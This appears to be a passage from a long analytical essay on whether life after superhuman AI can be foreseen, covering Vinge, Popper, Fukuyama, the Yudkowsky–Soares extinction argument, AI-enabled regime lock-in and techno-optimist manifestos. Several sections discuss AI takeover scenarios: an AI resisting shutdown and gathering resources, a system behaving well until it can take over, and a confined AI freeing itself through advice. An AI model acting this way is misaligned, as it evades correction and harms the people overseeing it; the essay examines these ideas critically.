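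Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the same discussion, examined the popular comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. He pointed out that insects do predict some human behavior. A butterfly instinctively treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and fleas and cockroaches have done well by living close to people. Humans might likewise predict the aspects of superhuman behavior that they can describe in their own terms.

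The comparison is less comforting than it looks, because a cockroach's instincts work only until somebody uses insecticide, which the cockroach cannot foresee from what it knows of the world. Predictions based on an insect's understanding can be accurate for years and still miss the event that matters most to the insect.

### Experience and expectation

Vinge's argument depends on a gap in intelligence. Historians have a separate argument about the gap between past and future that does not require a difference in intelligence.

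In *Futures Past*, the German historian Reinhart Koselleck uses two terms to describe how people relate to the past and the future. The "space of experience" is the past as people know it from their own memories and from what earlier generations have passed on. The "horizon of expectation" is the future as it exists in people's present hopes, fears and plans. Peasants in early modern Europe expected to live much as their grandparents had, so their expectations about this world stayed close to experience. Christians expected the world to end, but that belief concerned a life beyond this one, so ordinary experience could not refute it.

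Koselleck argued that the gap between experience and expectation widened in the modern era. Between about 1750 and 1850, which he called the "saddle time", revolutions, new technology and the idea of progress led people to expect a future unlike anything they or their ancestors had known. The past became less useful as a source of examples to copy. But the idea of progress still connected it to the future, because people could look at how far humanity had come and imagine it going further.

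Koselleck illustrated the horizon with a Soviet joke. Khrushchev announces that communism is already on the horizon, and a listener looks the word up and finds that a horizon is an imaginary line that moves away as one approaches it. One participant in the 1998 discussion said that the singularity would recede in much the same way, because people's understanding would grow along with their technology and they would never reach the point where everything became incomprehensible. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman might well see a horizon. But he thought the change could be too great for the same person to count as having lived through it, as with an embryo that becomes a child.

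### Simon's unprecedented change

The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon goes further than Koselleck and makes this question of identity central. In *History Begins in the Future* (2018), he argues that ideas of history, change and the future always come together. Enlightenment thinkers imagined one subject, such as humanity or reason, that develops through stages toward fulfillment. The campaign for women's suffrage fits this pattern, because its supporters could see it as a further stage in a development already under way.

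Simon thinks some expected changes would be "unprecedented", meaning that they would bring into existence a new subject with no past condition from which it could have developed. His leading example is sentient machines that outsmart people. They would not be a later stage of humanity, so nobody could describe their arrival as a continuation of the human story. He therefore pictures history as a series of breaks in which one subject replaces another. He calls this a "disrupted singular", in contrast to the "collective singular", Koselleck's term for the modern idea of history that gathers all separate histories into one.

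Simon thinks this matters for action because historians tend to make whatever is new seem familiar by finding precedents for it. If people worry about intelligent robots, a historian can reply that medieval Europeans were fascinated by automata too. Simon objects that such answers make a pressing concern seem trivial.

Simon's *The Transformation of Historical Time* (2019) proposes "evental" time as an alternative to "processual" time, in which each stage grows out of the one before. The Garage Museum of Contemporary Art's summary of his talk *The Time of Politics and the Time of Technology* links processual time to modern Western politics and evental time to technology, where people expect a single transformative event. People waiting for such an event see only a before and an after, so they have no equivalent of the political reformer who achieves half of a goal and leaves the rest to others.

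Simon's *Utopia Without Us?* (2020) challenges the assumptions of scholars who have suggested, in discussing books and films that imagine the Earth after humanity disappears, that a world without people could be a utopia. Simon argues that a person can stop seeing human extinction as bad without seeing it as good, let alone utopian. He also argues that anyone who calls such a world a utopia is still judging it by human standards, which nobody in it would hold. If he is right, even a complete description of a posthuman future would leave people unsure how to value it.

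Simon titled a 2022 chapter *Why We Can't Know Anything about a Truly Posthuman Future*, but his argument in *History Begins in the Future* cannot support a claim that strong. There he defines "unprecedented" by how people perceive a change, whatever the change turns out to be like. People may be wrong to perceive AI as unprecedented, so their perception is not evidence about what anyone can know.

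AI also fits his definition poorly. Companies build it, train it largely on human writing and choose what to reward. It has a past that people can study for clues about what it will do.

Simon's solution also contains a tension. He wants people to make sense of an unprecedented future by seeing the past as a series of unprecedented changes. But once such changes form a series, people can compare them, as Hanson did with his growth modes, and the future is no longer cut off from the past. The historian Arlinghaus, in *Tomorrow is the Question*, draws on both Koselleck and Simon but stresses that historical understanding remains relevant. In his account, people use stories that link past and future to narrow a future that would otherwise be completely open.

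### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper offered what he considered a logical proof that nobody can predict the course of history. It appears in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book aimed at thinkers who claimed to have found laws of historical development. Its central steps are these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
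2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends mainly on its second step, that we cannot scientifically predict the growth of our own knowledge. Someone who could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery, so it would not be a discovery of 2040. Popper held that no predictor, including a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. A superintelligence would therefore be unable to predict its own discoveries, though it might foresee what people will discover.

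If Popper's argument shows that life after superhuman AI is unknowable, it shows the same about every period since science began. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted quantum mechanics or the transistor, and both transformed the following century. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the arrival of AI places a special limit on what can be known. It implies that people have always planned without knowing what science would find, and they still built railways and pension systems that lasted for generations.

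New knowledge already makes plans outdated, and AI could make this problem much worse by speeding up discovery. Suppose a plan usually stays sensible for 30 years. If research ran ten times as fast and its results spread ten times as fast, the same plan would last three years. This loss of foresight would be serious but gradual, growing with the speed of research.

The argument also rules out less than its conclusion suggests. People can't predict the content of a discovery, but they can often predict that it will come, or how much it will achieve. Chip engineers forecast the number of transistors on a chip for decades without knowing which inventions would make the later chips possible. Popper himself allowed for conditional predictions in social science. For example, an economist can predict, without knowing future discoveries in physics, that a price ceiling well below the market price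 will tend to cause shortages.

### Acting without foresight

The strong claim implies that no action has a better expected long-term outcome than any other. Suppose a government must choose between careful development (A) and reckless development (B). If it knows nothing about what follows superhuman AI, it has no reason to think any outcome o is more likely after one action than the other, so it must treat P(o | A) and P(o | B) as equal. The expected value of the future after each action is the sum of P(o | action) × V(o) over all outcomes, where V(o) is the value of outcome o. This sum is the same for A and B, whatever the government values.

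If nothing could be known about life after superhuman AI, some choices would still differ in their effects before it arrives. Delay, for example, would give people more years of a life they understand. But nobody could defend a safety measure by pointing to the world it would lead to.

Ignorance about life after superhuman AI is a reason for caution only if the unknown outcomes are worse on average than the present. There is a decent case that they are, since people need particular temperatures, air and food, and a powerful system indifferent to them would have no reason to preserve those conditions. But anyone who makes that case is claiming to know something about life after superhuman AI.

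Vinge never acted as if the strong claim were true, since his own arguments required some knowledge of what superhuman minds would do. In his 1993 essay he named human extinction as one possible result. He also argued that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them advice that also set it free. He believed people could influence how events began, although he admitted that the right push might be hard to identify. By 1998 he was calling speculation about superhuman minds "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

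### Predictions that could survive

The best reply to the strong claim is that some predictions do not depend on following a superior mind's thoughts. Physical limits are the clearest example. A signal between Earth and Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes each way, so no system spread across both planets could react as a single fast mind. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so computation that erases information will always need energy. Vinge cautioned that some supposed barriers may turn out to be misconceptions, but these two rest on some of the best-tested physics. However, they are so loose that they are compatible with human extinction, universal luxury and almost anything in between.

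Incentives are more useful for predicting behavior. If many AI systems compete for resources, those that acquire resources and use them effectively will tend to make up a growing share of the total, however strange their thoughts are. This holds only while the competition lasts, since a single system that controlled everything would not face this pressure.

A third group of predictions starts from what most goals require. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that a capable agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to keep running, protect that goal from change and gain resources, because each helps it succeed. An observer could therefore predict some of its behavior without knowing the goal. The argument applies less well to a system with short, limited tasks, or to one whose training has made it accept being switched off. It also doesn't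 show whether people would do well, since an agent might gather resources to help them or to replace them.

A beginner can forecast that Deep Blue will win at chess because they know the program is built to win. These predictions about superhuman AI lack comparable knowledge of what its training has led it to pursue. People can start studying that in weaker systems before superhuman AI arrives, though the results may not apply to much stronger ones. How much anyone can predict about life after superhuman AI therefore depends partly on how well developers learn to set and check its goals.

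Even if AI reliably gave people what they wanted, forecasters would still have to work out what people would want once they could have far more than anyone has ever had, and experience offers little help with that.

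## AI as the end of history

It takes less foresight to predict an ending than to predict what people will want afterward, but writers use "the end of history" for at least four different outcomes:

- Extinction: every human dies.
- Replacement: humans may survive, but machines make the decisions that shape events.
- Final form: events continue, but nobody can find a better principle for organizing society.
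- Closure: some features of the world become permanent, which rules out most of the futures that were once possible.

Any of these can happen without some of the others. Machines might outlive humanity and go on changing for millions of years, or a human dictator might close off the future while humans, rather than machines, stay in charge. Final form and closure are easy to confuse because both are stable, but a final form lasts because nobody has a better idea, while closure can last even if nearly everyone can think of something better.

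### Extinction

The best-known recent argument that AI will kill everyone is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, humanity will die out, though critics dispute every step of the argument.

| Step | Main reply |
|---|---|
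| Developers don't design an AI's behavior. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they can't read its goals from those numbers. | People can control things they don't fully understand. Researchers can also test behavior, and they are learning to interpret the numbers. |
| Training on hard tasks produces systems that pursue goals persistently, because persistence gets results. | A system can work persistently at a task and stop when it is done, without any lasting aim for the world. |
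| Those goals will differ from the ones the developers intended. | Developers control training closely, and systems that learn from human writing pick up many human values. |
| A superintelligence with such goals would kill people, to use their resources and to stop them from building a rival. | Sparing humanity would cost it almost nothing, so even slight concern for people would be enough. |
| Humanity would lose the conflict. | Intelligence is no substitute for factories, experiments and access to the physical world. |
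| People get only one try, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake. | Failures in weaker systems will give warning while people can still fix them. |

Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about unintended goals with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, and gave them a taste for sugar and a desire for sex. Once they had the technology, people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those desires without spreading anyone's genes. An AI might likewise seem to share its developers' aims until it gains new abilities. Critics are right that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect and retrain a system. But much of their evidence is the mostly helpful behavior of current systems, which don't yet have the options a superintelligence would have.

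Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth's share to humanity. But Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. How little the AI would lose matters only if it cares about people at least a little, so the dispute depends on whether training makes it care.

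The reply about factories is a good objection to the idea of a sudden takeover by an AI confined to a data center. It is much weaker against an AI that waits, because companies have commercial reasons to connect capable systems to their factories and laboratories.

The claim that people get only one try is probably the most important point of disagreement. If AI improves in small steps, and systems slightly too weak to take over fail in the same ways as stronger ones, people can learn from those failures. However, a system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well until it can take over, so weaker systems might never show the failures people could learn from.

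The conclusion requires all six steps to hold. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 26 percent. That is far below the certainty of the book's title, but few people would accept a risk that high to their own lives.

Human extinction would end human history, but it might not end history altogether, since several machines with different goals could still trade, fight and change their plans.

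### Replacement by machines

Some people would consider it a success if machines replaced humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring, who would outgrow their makers and inherit the world.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed ordinary humans. He gave four reasons: no single authority decides for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain the most resources and power over time. Sutton said people can choose to regard these successors as their children and be proud of them.

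On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) collects readers' reactions, including that of the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. The remark doesn't strictly imply that, because superintelligence could spread through space while humans lived on. But in it Musk judges humanity by what its machines achieve rather than by how people's lives go.

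Few people seem to welcome human extinction, even in San Francisco, but a milder form of replacement is much more popular there, according to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). In this "handover", people survive in comfort but entrust their future to a benevolent AI. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence exists. The essayist Scott Alexander appears to favor a version in which people first become convinced that the AI shares their values, then let it arrange the world as it sees fit.

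Even if Sutton is right that replacement is inevitable, that does not make it good. Everyone's death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it. His argument for inevitability also has a gap, because countries have restricted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, however imperfectly, without a world government.

The comparison with children is also misleading. Children succeed parents who would have died anyway, and most want their parents to live as long as possible. If AI killed people or pushed them aside, it would deprive them of years of life or freedom.

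The successors might also have no experiences, in which case a galaxy full of them could contain nothing that matters to anyone. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI has experiences. In *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with Joseph Walker, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama said that one of the biggest unproven assumptions is that computers will become conscious once they reach the scale of the brain.

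A handover of power to AI also raises the problem of consent. Torres writes that almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence. This is an assertion, not a survey result, though supporters do seem to be a small minority. Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover and where most people's consent would come in. A vote would help only up to a point. The handover would be incomplete if voters could later take power back, and otherwise one generation would be deciding for all later ones.

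Replacement does not require a dramatic takeover or a vote, since people could also lose influence bit by bit as they delegate more decisions.

### Hegel, Kojève and Fukuyama

The philosophical idea of an end of history is much older than AI and does not imply human extinction. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) saw history as a process in which people come to understand themselves and their world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Alexandre Kojève*, he thought the early Athenians lived in harmony because they shared customs that nobody questioned. Socratic philosophy led people to question those customs, which divided the individual from the community. Later religions and philosophies were attempts to heal such divisions, but each produced new ones. History in this sense could end if people came to share a rational morality that left no basic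 division to overcome.

Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, put the desire for recognition at the center of this story. A master forces a slave to acknowledge his superiority, but gets little satisfaction from it because he doesn't value the respect of someone he despises. Meanwhile, the slave does the work that transforms the world, and so has the means and the motive to change it. The struggle ends only when all people recognize each other as equals under a common law.

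Kojève thought history had already ended in principle. He dated its end to Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, which carried the ideals of the French Revolution into Germany. Stoekl (1994) explains in *'Round Dusk* that Kojève regarded everything since then, which would include both world wars, as other countries catching up.

Fukuyama brought the idea to a wide audience with his article *The End of History?* (1989). He argued that liberal democracy with a market economy was the end of humanity's ideological development, meaning that no remaining rival system could satisfy people better, both materially and in their desire for recognition. He did not expect wars to stop or every country to become democratic soon.

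One successful rival would refute this claim, but nothing could fully confirm it, because nobody can show that no better principle remains to be discovered. Fukuyama doubts that a superintelligence would be well placed to discover one. He told Walker that political intelligence depends on context, since a policy that works in one part of India may fail in another, and that people would not give up power just because a computer advised them to. In his column *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he likewise argues that AI cannot build a new society by itself. These are good reasons to distrust a constitution that a machine derives from first principles, but weaker reasons to distrust a system that advises thousands of local governments and learns from the results. Fukuyama allows that a machine might make some progress by repeated trial.

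### Fukuyama's concession about science

Ten years after his original article, Fukuyama identified a different weakness in his argument. In *The end of history?* (The Independent, 1999), he wrote that history cannot end while natural science continues, because science drives history. He thought biotechnology would soon change human nature. This would end human history by abolishing human beings, and "a new, post-human history" would then begin.

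The problem is serious because Fukuyama's case for liberal democracy depends on human nature. If liberal democracy is the final form of government because it satisfies what people deeply want, changing what people want could make some other system the best one. *Natural Right and Biotechnology*, in the Claremont Review of Books, notes that this was the one objection Fukuyama admitted he could not answer, and presents his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) as an attempt to deal with it. In the book, he argued that governments should allow biotechnology for treating disease but restrict its use for enhancing people.

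But restrictions on enhancement would not be enough, because technology can change politics without changing human nature. Fukuyama told Walker that industrial mass production favored centralized governments, while the internet has undermined the shared facts that democracy depends on. He therefore holds that political forms will keep changing as long as technology does. In an afterword to a later edition of his 1992 book on the end of history, he still saw an overall logic leading toward more democracy, but denied that it was rigid. This claim about history's direction can be true even if history never ends.

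### Technological maturity and the solved world

Fukuyama's argument requires a condition that Bostrom calls technological maturity, in which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum physically feasible. A superintelligence might get there quickly, and after that no new invention would be left to upset the political order.

But politics could still change. Fukuyama argues that history cannot end while technology is still advancing, but it does not follow that history would end once technology stopped. The rules of chess have been nearly fixed for centuries, yet players keep finding new ways to play. There are also too many possible societies to try them all. If a constitution consisted of only 300 yes-or-no choices, there would be about 2 × 10^90 possible constitutions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence could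 rule out most of them by reasoning, but would have trouble proving that it had found the best.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what life would be like if transformative AI went well. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines could do everything better than people, so human effort would have no practical purpose. People could also reshape their own nature at will. Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten contrasts this world with the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, in which scarcity and disease still exist but society handles them more fairly.

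Malleable human nature is a problem for any theory that society has a final form. Hegel's successors judge a society by whether it satisfies the people in it. If rulers can redesign people to be satisfied, nearly any society can pass this test. The world state in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which breeds people for their castes and drugs away their unhappiness, would pass easily. A solved world might therefore have thousands of possible final forms, and satisfaction alone could not show which was best.

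Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom discusses only how humans would fare in such a world. It argues that the inhabitants would probably be mostly nonbiological minds and other new kinds of beings, and that any humans who lived to see it would want to change. If so, humans would be replaced in the solved world too, though perhaps voluntarily.

Kojève had already struggled with what people would do once nothing was left to achieve. In a footnote of 1946 he predicted that they would live on as contented animals, free for art, love and play. By 1959 he had decided that this made no sense. According to Stoekl, he reasoned that such creatures would build as birds build nests, and that their speech would be like the signals of bees. He turned instead to Japan, where he thought people had for centuries competed for recognition through elaborate forms with no practical purpose,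 such as the tea ceremony. Bostrom suggests similar activities for a solved world, such as keeping up inherited traditions and taking on tasks because a friend asks for them personally.

In his interview with Walker, Fukuyama says much of this has already arrived in video games, which give people an outlet for ambition with no real consequences. But he rejects the idea that people will run out of useful work, since no level of wealth has ever made them stop wanting more. His claim about desire is plausible, but it does not guarantee anyone a job, because people may want more things and still prefer machines to make them.

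### How AI could close off the future

Rulers have often tried to make their regimes permanent and have always failed. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove some of the main reasons for these failures. They conclude that a dominant institution equipped with AGI could probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is a claim about technical feasibility, not a forecast.

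Regimes change partly because their goals drift. Founders write a constitution or a holy book, and later generations reinterpret it. A digital institution could store its goals exactly, together with an AI that interprets them as the founders did. When a new situation came up, officials could consult an unaltered copy of that AI instead of arguing about the text.

Regimes also depend on people to enforce their orders. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd refused to fire on crowds and joined them. A government with AI enforcers could test one system for loyalty and then copy it millions of times.

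Finally, leaders die, and their successors may fight one another or want something different. Fukuyama told Walker that societies sometimes can't consider new possibilities until a whole generation has been replaced, and he opposes life extension partly for this reason. An AI has no natural lifespan and can move to new hardware when its machines wear out, so the regime would never have to choose a successor.

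All this requires that developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose, and that no outside rival is strong enough to overthrow the regime. Karnofsky thinks this century may be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied a much fuller argument, but it is still theoretical and concerns institutions that nobody has built.

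### The arithmetic of lock-in

Suppose a regime has the same chance h of breaking down every year. Its chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, so its chance of surviving T years is

(1 − h)^T

Even a very stable regime is unlikely to last long on this formula.

| Annual chance of breakdown | Survives 100 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
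| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.00007% | 99.99% | 99.3% | 50% |

A regime with a 1 percent risk of ending each year lasts a century on average, which would be a good record for a modern government. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut that risk by a factor of about 14,000.

Error correction can achieve reductions of this size for stored information. Suppose a regime keeps several copies of its goals in different places, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a given year. At the end of each year, the regime compares the copies and restores them all to the majority version. This fails only if most copies are corrupted in the same year. The annual chance of failure is about 0.03 percent with three copies, 0.001 percent with five and 0.00003 percent with seven. The rate with seven copies is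 below the level needed for an even chance of lasting a million years.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If some event, such as a war or a computer virus, corrupts all of them together once every 100,000 years on average, the chance of lasting a million years falls below 0.005 percent, however many copies there are. Most regimes have fallen to shared dangers of this kind, such as invasions, coups and economic collapse.

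AI enforcers would have the same problem. Copying one loyal system a million times removes the risk that individual soldiers will disobey, but it also gives them all the same weaknesses, so a trick that turns one against the regime could turn them all. The regime could protect itself by using several designs, but these may interpret its goals differently, which is the kind of disagreement it wanted to eliminate. It is therefore much easier to use error correction to preserve a regime's goals for a million years than to preserve the regime itself.

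The annual risk may also not be constant. A regime that has defeated its rivals and spread to other planets could become more secure as it ages. If its annual risk were 1 percent in the first century and halved every century after that, its chance of lasting forever would be about 13 percent. Uncertainty about the annual risk has a similar effect. Someone who is 90 percent sure that it will be 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will reduce it to practically nothing, should put the chance of the regime lasting a million years at about 10 percent. The long-run forecast then depends almost entirely on the probability given to near-perfect stability, the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

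A regime could do enormous damage without lasting a million years. A tyranny with a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 90 percent chance of outliving everyone born under it in its first few years, even though it would almost certainly be gone within 10,000 years.

The risk that a human regime locks in its goals and the risk that Yudkowsky and Soares describe depend on opposite assumptions about whether people can control AI. A dictator can use AI to hold power indefinitely only if the AI reliably does what the dictator wants, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction because nobody will know how to make it do so. Better methods of control would therefore reduce the risk of extinction but make a permanent dictatorship more feasible. If those methods fail, lock-in is still possible, because a superintelligence could preserve its own goals with the same techniques a regime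 would use.

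## Apocalyptic and utopian stories about AI

Predictions that AI will end history often resemble religious stories from about two thousand years ago. Critics tend to use this resemblance to dismiss warnings about AI, but the closest parallels are in promises of a wonderful future.

### Geraci's comparison with religious apocalypses

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human bodies so that people can live there. In texts such as the Book of Revelation, good people suffer because evil forces are at work in the world, but God will soon defeat those forces and establish a perfect kingdom. Sin has tainted ordinary human bodies, so the saved receive angelic ones.

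Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traced the same elements through four popular science books by Moravec and Kurzweil.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die |
| The new world, expected soon | God's kingdom | A virtual world of intelligent machines and human minds |
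| The new bodies | Glorified and angelic | Robot or virtual bodies for minds that run as software |
| Why it will happen | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there inevitably |

The parallel extends to details. Moravec and Kurzweil expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them accurately. They also expect intelligence to spread through space and turn the matter it reaches into an enormous thinking computer. Kurzweil himself has called this work a "spiritual quest", which supports Geraci's religious reading of it.

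The promise of immortality is the part of Moravec and Kurzweil's story that most resembles religion. It depends on the philosophical claim that a person is a pattern of mental activity rather than a particular body. If a machine copied someone's mind without harming the original, the copy might live forever, but the original person would still grow old and die. Moravec and Kurzweil reply that the copy is as good as the original. Building faster computers would not show whether they are right, so forecasts of computing power give little support to the promise of immortality.

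Geraci also argues that such beliefs result from the influence of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism on Western culture. He contrasts the West with Japan, where the Shinto tradition allows for sacred power in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Geraci argues that Japanese people welcomed robots into ordinary life, while Moravec and Kurzweil saw robots as a means of escaping it.

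The contrast is good evidence that culture affects how people picture robots. It is weaker evidence that religion produced the hope of uploading minds, because people in any culture who fear death have a reason to want immortality. China's first emperor sought an elixir of immortality two centuries before Christianity. Geraci wants people to discuss the religious claims openly because they influence how the public sees robotics and which research gets funding, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. He does not argue that the parallels make the forecasts false.

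### Apocalypse and catastrophe

"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for unveiling. In the religious sense, a better world follows the destruction of the old one. If AI killed everyone and nothing good came afterward, that would be a catastrophe but not an apocalypse in Geraci's sense.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) treats warnings of extinction as apocalyptic and describes a pattern of six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed, and the prophecy is that superintelligence will free people from them. Job losses and upheaval follow. Superintelligence then threatens to destroy humanity, researchers prevent this by giving it human values, and an age of abundance begins.

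To fill all six stages, Thelot has to combine the views of people who disagree. The hope of escaping the body comes mainly from optimists such as Kurzweil, and the threat of extinction from pessimists such as Yudkowsky. Thelot also writes that both the Christian and the AI story treat the cataclysm as necessary for paradise. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent the disaster they describe, and they expect no paradise after it.

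Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with current methods, whereas in Revelation the end comes whatever people do. The Bible also has conditional warnings. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, they repent, and God spares it. A successful warning looks like a failed prediction afterward, so it is hard to judge such warnings by counting how many disasters happened.

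### Andreessen's upward spiral

Some of the most widely read promises about AI come from people who fund or build it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues that technology can solve every material problem. He expects it to make physical goods as cheap as pencils and to support 50 billion people or more, many eventually on other planets.

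He calls his mechanism the "techno-capital machine", meaning markets and technology working together. New technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and entrepreneurs meet this new demand with further inventions. AI speeds this up by supplying intelligence, which he wants to combine with cheap energy so that each increases the other.

Andreessen denies being a utopian, saying he takes people as they are and expects change at the margin. Meyer (2023) disputes this in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is right about the scale of the promise, but Andreessen's utopia is not an end of history, because it has no final state. He wants the spiral to continue forever, and he lists Kojève's universal state among his enemies.

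The manifesto also has religious elements. Andreessen announces that he brings "the good news" and ends with a list of patron saints. The enemies he names include "existential risk" and "tech ethics", which he considers part of a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society. He calls slowing AI down a form of murder, because people would die whom AI could have saved. This argument leaves out the people AI might kill, and if AI is dangerous enough, the same reasoning condemns speeding it up.

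Andreessen also says too little about wages. He argues that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. For example, a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. The principle shows that people will have work to offer, but it doesn't show that the work will pay enough to live on. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, no employer has a commercial reason to pay that person more than 50 cents for that work.

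He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then a thousand times that. Americans use energy at an average rate of about 9 kilowatts each. If 8 billion people used a thousand times as much, they would release waste heat equal to more than half of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Nuclear power would not prevent this, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. To avoid the warming, people would have to use most of the energy in space.

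### Altman's intelligence age

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promises prosperity so great that everyone's life could be better than anyone's is now. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from the essay's publication would be December 2032. VentureBeat reported that the triumphs he expects include fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics.

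Altman's mechanism is much simpler than Andreessen's. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, can learn the patterns in any kind of data, and it gets predictably better with more data and computing power. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) objected that AI still made things up, behaved unpredictably and was expensive to build and run. Progress in AI's abilities has since supported Altman's view. AI systems could not do original mathematics when he wrote, but they have since solved famous open problems.

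But better learning explains only part of what Altman promises. An AI system might invent a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but governments would still have to agree on who pays for it and where to store the carbon. Altman argues that society must make computing power cheap and spread the benefits widely, or AI could become a scarce resource that mostly serves the rich. But he gives no reason to expect that companies and governments will do this.

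### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed account. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. They could help prevent or cure most diseases, including most mental illness, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

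Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with each task. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could have made many of them sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The argument relies partly on hindsight, since a researcher in 1990 could not have known which of thousands of biological curiosities would matter. Millions of AI researchers might get around this problem by investigating all of them.

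He does not expect a century of progress in a single year, because research needs more than intelligence. Cells take time to grow, many experiments must be done in sequence, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits also slow the use of new inventions. Accounting for these limits makes his forecast more believable than one in which a superintelligence solves everything at once.

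Some of his numbers are still too optimistic. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year and suggests that AI could compress this trend into a decade, reducing death rates by 95 percent or more. At 2 percent a year, they would fall by 87 percent in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95 percent.

He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person, ten years of such growth would raise income to about $12,400, a little below China's roughly $13,000. If the population also grew by 2.5 percent a year, income per person would be about $4,400 after five years and $9,700 after ten.

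Amodei is optimistic about AI but sees no strong reason to think that it will favor democracy, so he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a military lead through AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits. He hopes for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. He says little about what would stop the coalition from abusing a lead that no rival could challenge, a danger that Finnveden and his colleagues analyze in their work on lock-in.

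He thinks Andreessen's argument about comparative advantage holds for work in the short run, but expects it to fail once AI is cheap and better at nearly everything. He suggests a universal basic income as part of the answer and admits nobody has yet designed an economy for such a world.

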